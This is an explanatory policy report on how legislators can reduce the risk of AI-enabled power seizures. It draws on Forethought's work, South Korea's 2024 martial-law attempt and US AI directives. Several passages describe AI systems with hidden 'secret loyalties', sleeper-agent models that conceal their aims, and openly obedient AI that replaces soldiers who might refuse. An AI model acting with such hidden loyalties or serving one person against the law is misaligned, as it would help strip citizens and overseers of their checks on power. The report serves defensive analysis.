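# How elected leaders and legislators can reduce the risk of AI-enabled power seizures

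## What is an AI-enabled power seizure, and why does it concern elected officials?

In an AI-enabled power seizure, someone uses artificial intelligence to help take or keep political power by illegitimate means. A ruler needs soldiers to hold the streets, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. If machines could do their jobs, a refusal would matter much less. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. The systems they describe did not exist when they wrote, but they want governments to have rules in place before such systems arrive, and that work falls to people now in office.

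Coups, self-coups and entrenchment are forms of power seizure that predate AI. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, as when Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. In a self-coup, the person who seizes power already holds office. Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, shut down Congress in 1992 with the army's backing, and South Korea's president failed in a similar attempt in 2024. Entrenchment is slower, with an office-holder gradually removing the checks and elections that could force them from office. This happened in Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

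No sharp line separates self-coups from entrenchment. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on a podcast about AI risk, Davidson uses the term "executive coup" for both. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to gain more power, until outsiders conclude that the old legal order has gone. Often nobody can say exactly when it ended. This makes entrenchment hard for legislators to confront, because each step may be lawful and none looks like the moment to resist.

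Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Even without AI, established democracies have been more vulnerable to their own leaders than to coups. In 2025, Davidson gave Hungary as a recent example.

### How AI could remove the need for helpers

Davidson and colleagues start by assuming AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for controlling a state, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They assume it can also run robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025, they described such systems as far beyond any that existed.

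Part of their case for taking the assumption seriously is a calculation. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company in 2030 will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI did as much useful thinking per operation as a brain does, the company would have the equivalent of between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) workers. For comparison, about 20 million people worldwide do research and development. Each AI worker could run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. The company could also run fewer workers at higher speed. A system that thinks ten times faster than a person, around the clock, does thirty eight-hour days of thinking in one day. The calculation depends on the premise that AI matches the brain operation for operation, and it is rough,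 with results spanning four orders of magnitude. Still, even the lowest result is equivalent to a million expert staff whom nobody has to persuade to cooperate.

Such a workforce could serve a few people in three ways. One is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader rather than the law or the institution. ("Loyalty" here means how training disposes a system to act.) This could happen without a plot, because leaders have legitimate authority, obedient systems are convenient, and it is hard to specify what an AI system should do when an order, a statute and a court ruling conflict. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that, in a hurry to match a rival power, buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule on which prevails. They also imagine a popular president who publicly announces a plan to give the work of the executive branch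 to AI systems that put presidential directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan proceed and the systems take over the work.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. They worry most that, once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next, and eventually to the systems that governments and armies buy. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models to conceal an aim until they have a chance to act on it. Davidson and colleagues concede that the deception seen so far is basic and easy to discover. A true secret loyalty would also require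 more than a planted trigger for one abnormal behaviour, because the system would have to pursue the interests of that person or group flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for.

Exclusive access means a few people control AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Rising development costs could leave only one or two firms at the frontier, or a government could merge the leading projects into one. Automating AI research might also put the leading project far ahead of its rivals. Executives or officials in that project could then restrict the best systems to themselves, perhaps on security grounds. A head of state in that position would have better strategic advice, propaganda and legal advice than the opposition, the courts and the press combined.

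The three factors reinforce one another. Exclusive access makes a secret loyalty easier to create and harder for outsiders to find, because auditors would have weaker tools than the people they audit. A head of state with exclusive access could also use it to develop a political strategy for pushing openly loyal systems into the armed forces. And if a company replaces its engineers with AI that obeys the chief executive, it loses the people who might have noticed and reported tampering.

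Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as likely perpetrators. A company chief has exclusive access to the company's AI almost by default but no authority over soldiers or police, and so would have to rely on AI systems whose loyalty to the chief stays hidden through years of testing. A general already commands force, but in a mature democracy can expect other officers to refuse to go along. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that heads of state have the easiest path in one respect, because they can act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step.

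### Rule-makers whom the rules must bind

Only elected officials can pass the laws and approve the contracts that Davidson and colleagues recommend, and some of them head the governments that those laws would restrain. Legislators are also among the likely victims. Several of the report's imagined scenarios end with a president disbanding or replacing the legislature.

Davidson argues that an army of robots answering only to the president would go against the design of the US Constitution, which divides control of the military, but he is not confident that the text forbids one. Legislative inaction favours the executive, because without a statute on the question, a president can call personal obedience the normal chain of command.

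Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. But they argue that some are partly outside a leader's control, such as terms of service that an AI company enforces technically, and that removing others would harm powerful people who can fight back. They also suspect that many seizures are opportunistic. Someone who never planned a coup may attempt one if the means are available, so a rule that keeps the means out of reach could do much of its good before anyone intends to seize power.

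They also appeal to self-interest. Behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even the powerful should want strong protections. This argument is weaker for a sitting president, who already knows who holds power. It regains some force when applied to succession, because a leader who installs personally loyal AI sets a precedent for the next leader, who may belong to the other party. Davidson and colleagues give examples of similar restraint. George Washington declined a third term, and US senators have kept the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. Legislators of the governing party are in the most delicate position, because they may be asked to restrain a leader they support in order to protect against an unknown successor.

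### How likely is it?

The 2025 report calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no number. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pressed him for one, Davidson said about 10 per cent for the United States, without specifying a time period, and called the figure "very made up". He considered several steps fairly likely, including that a handful of companies will develop superhuman AI, that the government could take control of its use if it tried, and that chief executives will want more influence. He put two others at perhaps 40 per cent each: that somebody decides to do something egregious, and that the plan then works. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, and Davidson remarked that the total should perhaps be higher, since a seizure could come from a company or from the executive branch. The estimate is one researcher's informal judgement about a danger he has worked on extensively, and it shows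 only that he takes the threat seriously. He was more pessimistic about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have fewer checks left to remove, but gave no figure for them.

The most obvious doubt is whether AI will become capable enough. Forecasts vary widely. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but gave 2116 as the even-odds date for all human occupations. Company heads have predicted much earlier dates. Capabilities may also arrive unevenly. Davidson told AXRP he was surprised that studies had found AI persuasion to be near the top of the human range. He expected skill at long-range political strategy to come later than skill at coding or mathematics, where training can use quick, automatic feedback.

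One answer to doubts about AI's capabilities is that slower forms of power seizure require less capable AI. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues note that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, and selectively, against opponents. This would require a lot of competent clerical work but no superhuman strategist. Doubts about capability are therefore a stronger objection to the sudden robot coup scenario than to entrenchment.

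The technical obstacles are greatest for a company trying to seize power. Davidson acknowledged that a company could never be sure that a new testing method would not expose the loyalty hidden in its AI years later, and that real armed forces would run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, which no single model could easily control. Filan added that an executive who has learned to build AI with concealed aims ought to fear that the AI has concealed aims of its own. Davidson was not persuaded that this would deter a company, which might trust its own private tests, but he agreed that worry about misbehaving AI would make some executives hesitate.

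Opponents' AI may not be able to stop a faction that has powerful AI. Under exclusive access, the opponents' systems are worse. Under singular loyalty they might be equally good, but Davidson argues that the government owns the drones and the offices. An opponent's AI can analyse and advise, but it cannot install itself in a military robot or sign an official order. Two companies that build their systems separately can test each other's for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system operate a machine and give the other's the power to shut it down. Competition between AI companies therefore helps protect against secret loyalty and exclusive access, but it does little against a leader who openly orders obedient systems from all of them.

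In an interview with podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that gradual changes could be just as dangerous as a dramatic seizure of power. In her scenario, elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins, while a few very rich people decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public hears. Her article explains that governments now have a selfish reason to look after citizens, because healthy and educated workers pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue, much as it has in some oil-dependent states. Events could also move too fast for elections every four years to matter, and people who depend on AI for news and advice might not see what was happening.

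Hadshar reports that experts disagree about which of these dynamics matters most. She worries about them in combination, because wealth buys influence that makes a seizure easier, and a seizure brings more wealth and more control over information. *AI-Enabled Coups* had already made some of these points, including the comparison with resource-rich states. Economic drift is difficult for lawmakers to address because it may have no perpetrator. When an office-holder entrenches their power, however slowly, a law can forbid it or a court can reverse it. A widening gap in wealth calls for tax, competition and welfare policy, and rules on how governments and companies use AI can only supplement those policies.

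### What a legislature has to work with

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to set rules for the legitimate use of AI, oversee the leading developers, buy critical systems from several suppliers, and avoid a single central AI project unless other risks make one necessary. A legislature has five main instruments for putting this broad advice into practice.

Statute is the most durable tool. It can forbid a use of AI, impose duties on agencies or companies, or create an office to oversee them. In the United States, a bill needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so a law that restrains presidents usually needs a president's consent. Legislators often get round this by attaching the provision to a must-pass bill, which Congress passes almost every year, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy.

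Control over spending gives legislators more frequent leverage. The US Constitution bars spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by law, so Congress can refuse to fund an AI system, or fund it only on conditions such as independent testing or a second supplier.

Inquiry covers hearings, demands for documents, subpoenas and audits. It depends on people who understand the answers, so Davidson and colleagues want technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They also want AI companies to share sensitive information with representatives of all the major parties, so that no governing majority can keep it to itself.

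Confirmation is the power to approve or reject appointments. The US Senate votes on cabinet members, judges and senior military officers, and senators can ask nominees for public commitments before voting. Few parliaments elsewhere vote on so many appointments.

A legislature's last resort is to remove the leader from office. The U.S. House of Representatives can impeach a president by simple majority, but conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present, and no president has lost office that way. In most parliamentary systems, a simple majority can bring down a government in a single vote, though the prime minister's party usually holds most of the seats needed.

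## What stopped past power seizures, and which of those checks could AI remove?

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law on South Korea in December 2024 lasted about six hours. Legislators voted it down, but they could hold the vote only because some soldiers and officials had refused their orders or followed them slowly. AI systems built to obey the president would have carried out those orders without delay. This case and wider research on coups help show which checks depend on people's ability to refuse.

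### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon, a conservative, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that had rejected his budget and moved to impeach several officials. According to a later indictment, he had discussed martial law about ten times since March with military commanders and Kim Yong-hyun, who became his defence minister that September. Kim's predecessor had opposed the idea, and Yoon moved him to another post. At Kim's confirmation hearing, opposition members asked whether he would recommend martial law. Kim called such talk out of date and asked whether the military would follow the order.

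Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Several people at the meeting testified that Yoon simply told them his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He announced martial law on television at 22:27. An hour later, the army general he had put in charge issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, placed the media under military control and allowed arrests without a warrant.

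The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all Assembly members (151 of 300) vote to end it. Police had closed the entrances by 23:04, so the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, climbed the fence, and civilians helped other members past the police lines. Special forces began arriving by helicopter shortly before midnight. Staff piled furniture against the doors of the chamber and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At 01:02, the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. The troops began to withdraw nine minutes later. Yoon did not comply until about 04:30, when his cabinet lifted the decree.

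### What soldiers and officials did

Furniture and fire extinguishers would not have stopped armed special forces determined to get through. Their commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, told legislators that Yoon had phoned to demand that the troops break down the door and drag the members out. Kwak said he judged this illegal, ordered his men not to enter the chamber and forbade them to carry live ammunition. The deputy director of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, testified that he had refused Yoon's order to help arrest a list of politicians. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said he had ignored a request to track the politicians' locations because tracking them was illegal and arrests needed a warrant. The interior minister asked the fire service to help cut off power and water to news outlets critical of Yoon, but neither was cut off.

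Delay may have mattered as much as refusal. At 22:48, the troops asked for permission to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul. The command responsible for the capital turned down several requests because it did not know what the flights were for, and approved them only at 23:31. Soldiers reached the Assembly about twenty minutes later. With immediate approval, they might have arrived soon after 23:00, while members were still climbing the fences. Troops sent to seize the election commission's servers also drove slowly and pulled in at rest stops, and some stopped to eat at a convenience store.

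Much of this account comes from officers and officials who were under investigation and had good reason to emphasise their own resistance. Cho's police had blocked the Assembly's gates, and investigators found that he had met Yoon that evening and received a list of people to arrest. Kwak had himself sent the troops. Poor planning also helped the attempt fail, because Yoon gave the order to break into the chamber only between 00:40 and 00:50, when the session was starting.

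It is therefore impossible to say how much each group contributed, but each needed the other. Troops willing to clear the chamber could have prevented the vote. The vote gave officers who disobeyed a decision of the legislature to rely on, rather than only their own reading of the law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the commanders who refused probably averted something much worse.

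### The courts and the reforms

Removing Yoon took another four months. The first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because his party boycotted the vote, leaving only 195 members present, and impeachment needed 200 votes. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove him in April 2025, finding that the decree lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures.

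The courts had more trouble detaining Yoon. When investigators brought an arrest warrant to the presidential residence on 3 January 2025, the Presidential Security Service used barricades to keep them out, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. They arrested him on their second attempt, on 15 January. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for offences that included obstructing the arrest and violating ministers' right to deliberate.

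A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He argues that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he meant only to warn the opposition. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon is also appealing a 30-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.

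In July 2025, South Korea's National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to ban anyone from obstructing legislators and to bar soldiers and police from the building unless the Speaker approves (International IDEA, *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach*, 2025). The amendment makes clear that an order to block legislators is unlawful, but it still relies on soldiers and police to obey the law rather than the president. Future plotters also know that they have to stop the Assembly from voting to lift martial law. In 2017, a military intelligence unit had already drafted a plan to detain legislators so that the Assembly would not have enough votes to lift it.

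A proposed constitutional amendment would have helped more, because martial law would have lapsed unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. A president could then no longer have prolonged it by locking members out. Six parties, including the governing Democratic Party, backed the amendment, which needed 191 votes in an Assembly that then had 286 members. Yoon's former party boycotted the vote on 7 May 2026 and threatened a filibuster the next day, and the Speaker dropped the amendment (The Straits Times, *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). The Democratic Party set up a task force in September to try again (Son 2026, *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution*).

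The soldiers who refused still have little explicit protection. Article 25 of the law on military service tells personnel to obey their superiors' official orders. In November 2025, the defence ministry proposed letting them refuse clearly illegal orders without penalty. Opposition members argued that soldiers could abuse this right and that it would disrupt the chain of command. In February, the ministry submitted a version with a right to raise objections. By June 2026, it was considering a two-step system in which a soldier would first object, so that someone could assess the order's legality, and could then refuse in specified cases, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. The Assembly did agree in May 2026 to make education about the constitution compulsory for troops, so that they can recognise illegal orders,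 as Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다* reported.

### What research says about why seizures fail

*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, about half of which failed. *Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) tries to explain why some coups succeed and others fail, using a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants, mostly about coups in Ghana.

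Singh argues that a coup is closer to a coordination game, where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. He rejects the common views of a coup as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Most officers want above all to avoid a fight within the army and to avoid ending up on the losing side. Each therefore tries to guess what the rest will do, and a plotter wins by convincing them that the outcome is already settled. This is why plotters seize broadcasting stations, and why coups by the most senior officers, who can most easily create this impression, succeed more often than those from lower ranks.

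Yoon's failure fits this account well. He made his announcement on national television but never controlled what people saw next. Lee livestreamed himself climbing the fence, the leader of Yoon's own party publicly condemned the decree, and 190 legislators voted against it on camera. By about one in the morning, any officer with a phone could see that the president was losing. But a theory of expectations is easy to fit to a case once the result is known, and Singh's dataset ends in 2000, so it doesn't include Yoon's attempt. The dataset also covers only attempted coups. It leaves out plots that people abandoned because they expected the army to refuse, so research of this kind may miss much of the good that the prospect of refusal does.

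Research on gradual decline relies on comparisons between countries. Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, so if the risk were 4 per cent in an ordinary year, it would be 7 per cent in a year with an emergency. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the emergency from its causes. A war or an economic collapse can lead to an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and leaders who already intend to dismantle the checks on them have more reason to declare an emergency.

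*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021) used data on episodes of democratic decline since 1900 to study separately whether a democracy starts to decline and whether a declining democracy avoids collapse. Only about one in five democracies avoided collapse once a sustained decline had begun. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more resilient. This is an association, and the causation may partly run the other way, since a leader who is dismantling a democracy usually attacks the courts early. The measures also depend heavily on ratings by country experts, who may judge a country's courts more harshly when they know that its democracy later failed.

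The effect of a strong legislature is even harder to isolate, because a legislature's formal powers matter little when its majority supports the leader. South Korean voters elected an opposition majority in April 2024, and opposition members later cast 172 of the 190 votes against martial law. Had the president's supporters held the majority, the legislature might not have voted at all, even under the same constitution.

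None of these studies includes a case in which machines replaced a substantial share of soldiers or officials, so their implications for AI are inferences from how the checks worked among people.

### What automation does to each check

The need for many people's cooperation is the check most vulnerable to AI. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing to take part or revealing the plot. The chance that none of them does either is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI cuts the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people's decisions are not independent, because they watch one another. But Yoon's plan called for about 1,580 troops as well as police, and nobody could have vetted all of them for loyalty.

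Singh's theory suggests that partial automation could also have a large effect. If officers know that a third of the force consists of drones that will certainly follow the president's orders, they have more reason to expect the president to win, and so to go along, even if the drones never fire. If officers knew instead that the drones would refuse an illegal order, the effect would favour the legislature. This is one reason to decide before a crisis how such systems should behave.

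As machines take over tasks, people lose the chance to refuse to do them, and this may happen first with clerical tasks. Tracking a politician's phone takes only software and access to the data, while clearing a barricaded chamber without soldiers would take capable robots. In Korea, the police chief's claimed refusal to track politicians mattered because the request had to go through the police. If the president's staff could run the search themselves, the police would have no chance to refuse. Leaders can already replace people who object, as Yoon did with his defence minister, but replacing them takes time and attracts attention. In September 2024, opposition politicians cited the appointment of the new minister, Kim, as a sign that Yoon was preparing for martial law.

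Delay is a weaker form of refusal, but often a safer one, because an officer who asks for more paperwork or stops for noodles can deny having disobeyed. Forethought argues more broadly that the slowness of large bureaucracies has always limited how far leaders can impose their will, and that AI could remove much of this friction. The helicopters waited 43 minutes for clearance because someone applied an ordinary rule about restricted airspace to a flight with no stated purpose, which did not require courage. An automated system could apply the same rule more consistently than a person, but only if its designers had made it impossible for the president's office to override it.

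Forethought observes that takeovers usually need secrecy, because too many people would object if they knew. A plot is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Yoon's circle told most soldiers nothing until they were on their way, but warnings of martial law still reached the opposition three months ahead. The president's office dismissed them as groundless. A leader who used AI to draft the decree, the arrest list and the deployment plan could avoid involving many of the people who might have talked.

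Protest works partly by changing the minds of the people sent to suppress it. Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute part of the gap to soldiers and police, who are more likely to change sides when protesters do not threaten them. Part of the gap may also arise because people choose non-violence where they already have a better chance. But the mechanism was visible in Seoul, where a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle during the struggle at the Assembly and asked whether he was ashamed, and he walked away. A machine in his place would not feel shame, and automated surveillance could identify organisers before a crowd gathers. The general strike that a union federation called that night would also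 have less force in an economy that needed fewer workers.

Protests would still influence legislators, judges and voters, as long as those groups still had power. Large demonstrations took place in the week between the failed impeachment vote and the successful one, though nobody can show that they caused members to change sides.

Court orders tell people what the law requires and threaten those who disobey with punishment. Automated systems that answer only to the leader would weaken both effects, because they would ignore rulings and could not be deterred by prison. Investigators reached Yoon on the second attempt partly because his guards did not keep up their resistance. Armed machines around the residence might have resisted indefinitely. The people who command and maintain the machines would still face the threat of prison, but there would be fewer of these people, and a leader could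 choose and reward them more easily.

### Would AI leave a better record?

Automation could also make some abuses easier to catch. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in text and automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. Inspectors could also test a system with thousands of imaginary illegal orders before it is deployed, which no army can do with its generals.

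The Korean investigations give this argument some support. The former prime minister testified that he had known nothing in advance, but footage from security cameras, which record automatically, then showed him reading martial-law documents in the presidential office before the announcement.

But leaders can tamper with records. The courts found that Yoon had falsified the official proclamation to hide the lack of cabinet deliberation and later destroyed it. He was also charged with directing an army commander to delete records from secure military phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*. A president who controls the AI systems may also control their logs. Companies may be unable to help because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, as Forethought notes.

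An audit can also come too late. The footage and documents helped to convict people after the attempt had failed, but only two hours and 35 minutes passed between Yoon's announcement and the Assembly's vote. An audit could have stopped a seizure that fast only if it had found the problem beforehand or alerted someone outside the president's control within minutes. Inspection can replace some of what soldiers and officials now do. But while the soldiers at the chamber door in Korea knew their orders without any special access, an inspector needs independence, access to the systems and the power to shut them down.

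## What can a president, prime minister or governor do alone, and does it last?

A president could appoint such an inspector by order, without waiting for the legislature, but could usually dismiss the inspector just as easily. Much of what heads of government can do alone about AI is also easy to undo. They run the agencies that buy and use AI, so they can tell those agencies what to buy, what to test and what never to do. They can also choose who is in charge, publish the rules their staff follow, and ask companies for promises. None of this needs a vote, except some appointments. A prime minister with a secure majority has less need to act alone, because parliament will usually pass what the government proposes. Even so, prime ministers set many rules personally. British ministers, for example, work under a Ministerial Code that each prime minister issues and can rewrite.

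### Orders to agencies

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two requirements for the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. Agencies must include both requirements in their contracts, though national security systems may be exempt. Forethought wants Congress to refine the requirements and put them into law, but thinks current methods of measuring truth-seeking and neutrality are inadequate.

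An honest model would be less useful for propaganda and less likely to tell a leader only what they want to hear. But a truthful, neutral model can still carry out an illegal order, such as compiling an accurate list of opposition politicians' addresses. The executive branch also decides what counts as ideological, so a leader could use the neutrality rule to press suppliers for friendlier answers.

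Civilian agencies have broader guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires them to appoint chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI uses. It also sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, have people oversee them and let those affected appeal, though a chief AI officer can waive these safeguards in writing. The guidance covers much of federal law enforcement but excludes national security systems, the ones that would matter most in a coup.

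### What happened to the list of prohibited uses

For a time, military and intelligence agencies had a list of forbidden uses of AI, in a framework that accompanied Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Among other things, the framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

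Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its list. It bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. It also orders a new governance policy, a classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, all within 90 days.

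An official can check a request against a list of named uses, but a ban on unlawful surveillance is harder to apply because someone must first decide what the law allows. That person will often be a lawyer who works for the president. Parts of the old list had the same weakness. For example, its ban on suppressing speech covered only unlawful suppression. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the change for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the text but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

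The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. This makes military sense, since soldiers should not lose a system in battle because its supplier objects to the war. But Davidson and colleagues counted limits that companies enforce technically among the few safeguards partly outside a leader's control. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Department of Defense's classified networks, so companies that object are also easier to replace now.

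### The White House accord

Leaders can also ask companies for commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to:

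- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, although AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies make the specific commitments, and the four layers don't limit how the president or federal agencies may use AI.

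The accord could still help against secret loyalties, because an outside auditor might find one that a rogue employee had planted. The accord would help less if the chief executive were responsible. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it calls for companies to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended", and a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what the chief executive intended. The auditor and the board committee would then have to confront the chief executive.

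On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord has no penalty if it hasn't.

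### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice-president and the defence secretary. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report. The report is due around 12 February 2027.

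The force is an advisory body. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will send its findings to the president and his chief of staff, and under its charter, it is to propose ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents using existing legal powers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has told AI companies to report incidents, but it is still considering whether the law should require them to. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes no text from the charter but says the final report will cover civil liberties, which could include the government's own use of AI. The force has also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,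 objected that Congress had not authorised the force's strategy. Trump can change or dissolve the force on his own, just as he created it.

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November to work with Clayton's. Its founding memorandum names foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in unlawful conduct as the threats, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum doesn't list abuse by federal officials separately. Prosecutors are also expected to notify the task force, when it asks, before they open AI cases or bring charges. A prosecutor looking into a senior official's use of AI might therefore have to warn the department's political leadership first.

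Control over staff can matter as much as any order. The small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models has had no permanent leader for months and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it influence and money. The centre's independence depends on decisions that the executive can make without a vote.

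### Rules that a leader can revoke

An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Seventeen months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), he signed an order creating a similar but voluntary review. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for 16 months under Trump, but he could have ended it at any time. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* concludes that safeguards should not depend on a cooperative executive, because the safeguards' supporters will not always be in power.

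The leader who wrote a rule, like any successor, can withdraw it or grant an exception when it starts to get in the way. Voluntary limits may also be most common where a country needs them least, because a leader who plans to misuse AI will avoid limits on it, while leaders who would never misuse it have little reason to refuse them.

Rules that a leader can revoke can still do some good, because revoking them can be politically damaging. In October 1973, President Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed, even though a Justice Department regulation protected the prosecutor. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, with stronger protection under a new regulation. The following July, the Supreme Court held that this regulation bound the executive branch for as long as it remained in force, and that Nixon had to hand over his tapes. The administration could have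 tried to revoke the regulation, but Congress was already considering impeachment.

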